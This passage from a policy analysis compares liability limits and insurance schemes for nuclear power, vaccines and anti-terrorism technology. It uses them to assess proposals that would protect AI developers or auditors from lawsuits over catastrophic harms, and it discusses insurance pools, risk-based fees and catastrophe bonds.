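Even good drug trials miss some side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, and 2,000 people could suffer it once two million take the drug. This risk is tolerable in medicine because the injuries happen one at a time. Doctors report them, the FDA looks for a pattern, and it can act before most of the 2,000 are hurt. A catastrophe caused by an AI model might happen all at once, with no earlier injuries to warn regulators. Approval of AI models would therefore have to catch more dangers before release than FDA approval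 does, even though the tests available for AI are worse.

#### What approval of a model should be worth in court

Neither group proposes immunity in exchange for approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants lawmakers to spread liability proportionately between the developer of a model and the companies that build on it.

The court decisions support keeping developers liable. Suppose an auditor gives a model a favorable report in March, and in May the developer's engineers learn of a trick that defeats its safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could block the trick or withdraw the model without anyone's permission. If it did neither and an attack followed in June, the March report wouldn't excuse it. The developer would be in the same position as the maker of Phenergan, which could have strengthened its warning but didn't.

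Protection would be easier to justify if officials had required a specific safeguard and forbidden the developer to change it. An emergency order might, for example, let a model stay in use only with a particular filter. A developer that obeyed shouldn't have to pay damages just because a jury would have preferred a different filter. Congress could limit that protection to the filter and leave the developer liable for everything it was still free to improve.

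## Liability limits for nuclear power, vaccines and anti-terrorism technology

When Michigan's courts dismissed claims against drug makers, nobody else compensated the patients. For nuclear power, vaccines and anti-terrorism technology, Congress limited what companies owe but also required insurance or set up a fund to compensate victims. These arrangements all depend on an official license or approval, but they differ greatly in who pays victims and how much.

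### Nuclear power

Anyone who runs a commercial reactor in the United States needs an operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, says many suppliers would probably have stayed out of the industry in the 1950s without a limit on liability. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, caps what license holders owe the public after a release of radiation and requires them to guarantee a large sum in return.

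The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts:

1. **Private insurance.** Each site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.
2. **The industry pool.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. They owe nothing until there is an accident.
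3. **A surcharge.** If that still isn't enough, each owner pays up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

The Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability at about $16.3 billion. If damages exceeded that, Congress would have to consider further relief, but the act doesn't specify where the money would come from, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes.

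Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners split the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The act limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so the last victims might wait until the fifth year for their money.

The system also makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group, an industry group, notes that one federal court handles all the claims and the insurance covers everyone who might be liable, so victims don't have to work out whether to blame the operator or a supplier. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a severe release of radiation, operators waive most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the radiation caused their injuries. Ordinary home and business insurance excludes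 nuclear accidents, so most victims would have no other coverage.

The biggest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, and also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The NRC decided that the accident wasn't an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the operator didn't have to waive its defenses. No American accident has yet cost enough to draw on the industry pool.

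#### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against damage above it. The subsidy is worth roughly the expected damage above the cap:

yearly chance of a disaster × (damage − cap)

If a disaster would cause $90 billion of damage and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening at a given reactor each year, the subsidy is 0.00001 × $73.7 billion = $737,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is $7.4 million.

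Published estimates of the subsidy vary just as much. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that the subsidy was probably less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant, at a time when the cap was about $10 billion. *Price-Anderson Act*, by the campaign group Green Scissors, lists the act as a subsidy despite its official budget cost, which is zero because the government hasn't had to pay for a disaster above the cap.

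The Fukushima accident in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one American site released radiation in the same way, the liability cap would be $47.8 billion, because the owners would pay into the pool once for each of the three reactors.

Small reactors show how a size threshold can weaken such a system. Reactors below 100 megawatts are not part of the industry pool, and their total liability is capped at $560 million. One proposed design puts six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Together they would produce 462 megawatts, but the site would need at most $74 million of private insurance. The federal government would pay for damage beyond the insurance, up to the $560 million limit.

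### Vaccines

In the 1980s, lawsuits drove some makers of childhood vaccines out of the market, and the rest raised their prices, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. Anyone who believes that a covered vaccine injured them must go through a federal compensation program before suing the manufacturer.

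She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The program has a table of vaccines, injuries and time periods. The American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains that if her injury is in the table and began within the listed period, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the evidence points to another cause. For any other injury, she has to prove that the vaccine caused it.

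The program pays medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable lawyers' fees, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death, according to HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs it. Congress set these limits in 1986 and hasn't raised them, so inflation has removed roughly two thirds of their value.

The money comes from a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The tax is therefore $0.75 on a flu shot and $2.25 on a shot against measles, mumps and rubella. PolicyRisk puts the fund's balance at about $4.6 billion and its payments so far at more than $5 billion. Everyone who pays for vaccines, including insurers and governments, thus helps compensate the few people whom vaccines injure.

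Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a whooping cough shot in 1992, when she was six months old. The program rejected her claim, and her parents sued the manufacturer, arguing that a safer design existed. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held 6 to 2 that the act bars all claims over a vaccine's design. Patients can still sue if the company made the vaccine badly or gave inadequate warnings. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the ruling left nobody to make sure manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced.

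The tax doesn't address her objection, because it depends on the number of diseases a vaccine prevents, not the number of injuries it causes. A manufacturer that makes its vaccine safer pays the same tax. The program compensates injured people but does little to encourage manufacturers to take care. The weak incentive matters less for vaccines, which the FDA reviews thoroughly before approval, than it would for AI models.

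A fund can also offer injured people too little. Most people injured by COVID-19 vaccines have had to use a separate federal program, which gives them only one year to file and doesn't cover pain and suffering or legal fees.

### Anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies worried that a single failure of a security product could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for two main levels of protection against lawsuits over acts of terrorism.

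The first is *designation*. DHS decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and that amount caps the seller's liability. According to DHS, plaintiffs must also sue in federal court and can't collect punitive damages, and the court reduces their award by whatever they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance. A designation typically lasts five years.

*Certification* adds a much stronger defense. DHS must find that the product will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. If the seller is then sued, the court must presume that it should dismiss the case. Frederick Benson, who co-wrote an analysis published by the law firm Covington & Burling, notes that a victim can overcome this presumption only by showing that the seller deliberately deceived the government when it applied.

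Suppose DHS requires a seller of bomb detectors to carry $50 million of insurance, and the detectors miss an attack that does $300 million of damage. With a designation, victims who win their lawsuits share at most $50 million. If the seller has a certification, they probably get nothing from it, and the insurer may never have to pay. In either case, the act creates no fund to cover the victims' remaining losses.

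DHS approved 75 technologies in 2025, according to an official review republished in UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*. If 2025 was typical and approvals last about five years, roughly 375 are in force at any time. DHS's *Approved Technologies* includes bomb-sniffing dogs, vehicle barriers and the Chicago Cubs' security program at Wrigley Field. It also includes IntelliSee, software that uses deep learning to spot guns on security video, so at least one AI product already has this kind of protection.

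GTSC's *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012) lists among the criteria for designation a substantial likelihood that the seller wouldn't deploy the technology without liability protection. The Cubs would probably have provided security at Wrigley Field even without that protection. An AI safe harbor with a similar criterion would face the same difficulty, since every developer could claim that fear of lawsuits was holding back its next model.

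By late 2015, no court had tested the act's protections, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). A test seemed likely after October 1, 2017, when a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel shot at a music festival and killed 60 people. MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the festival grounds, and had hired a security company whose services DHS had certified. In 2018, MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts not for money but for a declaration that the act protected MGM too.

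The victims' lawyers answered that the certification covered the security company, not the hotel, and that DHS had never declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM then settled for $800 million, of which its insurers paid $751 million. No judge decided whether the SAFETY Act applied. The victims received compensation because MGM had ordinary liability insurance and chose to settle, which the act does not guarantee.

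### The nuclear model applied to AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. The most detailed attempt to apply Price-Anderson to AI is *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) by Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company. Trout proposes special rules for events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, without proof of carelessness, and its total liability would be capped. It would also have to carry insurance.

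Trout argues that the cap costs victims little, because bankruptcy already limits what they can collect. He thinks victims would be better off with insurance and a cap well above what a developer could pay by itself. He also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

Insurance would also help with what economists call the *winner's curse*. The developer that most underestimates a danger is likely to move ahead fastest. A developer required to buy insurance would pay a premium each year based on the insurer's estimate of the danger, instead of relying on its own estimate until something goes wrong.

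Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends that a few leading developers each carry at least about $2 billion in insurance for named catastrophic risks. They couldn't use a *pure captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the parent would be checking itself. Ideally they would form a *mutual*, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to offer the coverage jointly.

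Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such coverage for 6 to 10% of the policy limit a year, compared with the roughly 0.2% that nuclear operators pay. He expects the market for coverage much above $500 million to fail without intervention. If a $2 billion policy were available at 10%, it would cost $200 million a year, or about 6% of the yearly AI spending of a developer just over the FRONTIER Act's "very large" threshold. The developer could afford this, but the expense would give it a strong reason to find a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

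#### Would insurers make AI safer?

Some evidence from the nuclear industry is encouraging. American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and makes recommendations. The utilities' own mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. Trout describes how the institute once got a utility's two top executives fired by taking its ignored warnings to the utility's board and the NRC.

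Insurers also estimated the danger better than officials did. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that in the 1970s insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. But serious incidents are rare, so this is weak evidence that insurers can price an unfamiliar catastrophe. Trout also credits insurers with much of the fall in nuclear safety incidents since then, but the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the two effects are hard to separate.

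The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, doubt that insurers will price AI coverage in a way that rewards safer developers. Trout concedes that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, so as not to create evidence of negligence. This makes lawsuits less likely to succeed, but it also makes another breach more likely. Partly for this reason, he wants liability that doesn't require proof of negligence, so that insurers would save money by preventing harm instead of hiding it.

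He also argues that crude insurance pricing would still do some good. Premiums that rose with the scale of a developer's operations would discourage it from expanding too fast, even if the insurer couldn't tell how careful the developer was.

#### Where the comparison is weak

AI has far fewer companies to share the cost than nuclear power. If six developers had to fund a nuclear-sized pool of $15 billion, each could owe $2.5 billion after a disaster, almost 16 times the maximum for one reactor. They might have to pay just as customers and investors were abandoning the whole industry, so an AI pool should collect at least part of its money in advance.

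The pool's coverage is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear power. Instruments can detect a release of radiation and trace it to a reactor. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much coverage incidents of different severity need. If a criminal used two companies' models to plan an attack, a rule that makes "the developer" exclusively liable wouldn't settle which company pays.

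Insurance also requires a limit on the largest possible loss, according to a classic list of conditions that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on. Price-Anderson's $16.3 billion would cover only about 0.3% of the $5 trillion cyberattack that Dean Ball imagines. The nuclear model is much more useful for a disaster that costs $2 billion or $20 billion, which is still well within the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

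#### Government as the insurer of last resort

For larger losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests copying all three layers of the nuclear system, with private insurers paying first, the industry second and the government last. In return, the government could demand better security, more transparency or a share of the premiums. The paper notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, but that is because no accident has exceeded the first layer. Under current law, the third layer is only a commitment by Congress to consider the matter.

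*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers for risks too large to insure. Before each large training run, a developer would pay a fee based on *effective compute*, the number of training operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms, which the fixed 10^26 threshold doesn't account for. The fee would also depend on the estimated risk, unlike the old nuclear fees, which rose only with a plant's power output, so the only precaution they rewarded was building a smaller plant.

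To estimate the risk, officials would survey experts, including the developers' own, using a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group expected:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 30% of experts say the yearly risk of a disaster is above 1%, but the group had predicted that 15% would say so. Those experts each score ln 2 = 0.69. If 40% call the risk negligible and the group had predicted 60%, each of them scores −0.41. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they believe most others will too. Officials would leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, so the developer couldn't lower the fee by lying.

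The mechanism rewards surprising agreement rather than accuracy, so the survey won't reveal a blind spot that most experts share. After an existential disaster, nobody would be left to correct the estimate. A developer could also exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The fee would work mainly as a tax on dangerous training runs.

He would use the revenue to support safety research through *quadratic financing*, which favors projects with many backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The subsidy would encourage developers to pay for research that benefits all of them, but it wouldn't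 compensate victims.

### What developers can buy today

Ordinary business policies probably cover many small AI accidents, because few of them mention AI and courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favor. Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions. Catastrophes are largely uninsured already. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that standard policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payment for any single claim.

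According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance for the lawsuits they face, even though these lawsuits involve much smaller harms than the disasters experts warn about. Big technology groups can insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, but smaller developers can't easily do the same.

Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), are trying to fill the gap. Fortune (2025) describes AIUC's plan to sell standards, audits and liability coverage together. This combination could make audits more reliable, although it looks like a conflict of interest. An auditor that also insures the product has to pay for the damage when it overlooks a flaw, while one that only collects fees loses little, at least at first. The fire insurers that backed UL in its early years were in the same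 position as an auditor that insures. The effect depends on the size of the policy, and a small policy for a customer-service agent is little evidence that AIUC could insure a frontier model.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers could also raise money from investors through *catastrophe bonds*, which regulators could make a condition of a license. Investors would put, say, $500 million into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them interest. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would release the money and the investors would lose it. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. But a license that relied on such bonds should direct the payment to victims, and the contract would need to define the trigger clearly enough to avoid years of dispute between investors and victims.

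Compulsory insurance can be almost as strict as a license. Oil tankers need liability coverage to dock at nearly all the world's major oil terminals. When tankers couldn't get it for Iranian oil, Iran's exports collapsed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If Congress required $2 billion of AI coverage and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would stop frontier development as effectively as a ban. To avoid this, a legislature would have to set up a mutual or joint insurer before the requirement took effect.

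### Who would pay under the AI proposals?

The liability limits for nuclear power, vaccines and anti-terrorism technology each come with at least some insurance or a fund, but the AI bills that protect developers or auditors from lawsuits generally include neither.

| Law or proposal | Protection | Who pays victims | Fund or compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Cap of about $16.3 billion | Insurers, then all reactor owners | Both insurance and an industry pool |
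| Vaccine program | No claims over design | A fund that a tax on vaccines supports | Fund |
| SAFETY Act designation | Cap at the required insurance | The seller's insurer, up to the cap | Insurance |
| SAFETY Act certification | Presumption of dismissal | Often nobody | Insurance, but it may never pay |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Certificate as a defense | Nobody, except after intentional misconduct | Neither |
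| RISE Act | Protection when professionals use the model | The professional, if she was careless | Neither |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for the largest disasters | Nobody, unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Neither |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5(q) | Immunity for auditors | The developer, if it is liable and can pay | Neither |

When a nuclear disaster exceeds a reactor's private insurance, every other reactor owner contributes to the compensation. Under Illinois's failed SB 3444, by contrast, victims of an AI disaster that reached $1 billion in property damage would have had no claim against a developer that was merely careless.

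Section 5(q)'s test for willful misconduct comes from the PREP Act, which Congress paired with the compensation program that now handles COVID-19 vaccine injuries. The FRONTIER Act copies the PREP Act's liability protection but not the compensation program, so victims would usually have to rely on suing the developer.

Some proposals would add insurance without taking away victims' rights. Weil wants compulsory insurance together with stricter liability. The opinion piece on Common Dreams would require frontier developers to get a federal license before selling shares to the public. The license would require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms".

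If Congress decided to limit developers' liability, it could borrow from the nuclear and vaccine systems. A developer might have to carry $2 billion of insurance, and an industry pool, partly funded in advance, could cover larger losses. Unlike the vaccine tax, premiums and pool payments should rise with the danger of each developer's models. Victims would give up the chance of an unlimited judgment, which a bankrupt developer couldn't pay, in exchange for a smaller sum they could collect.
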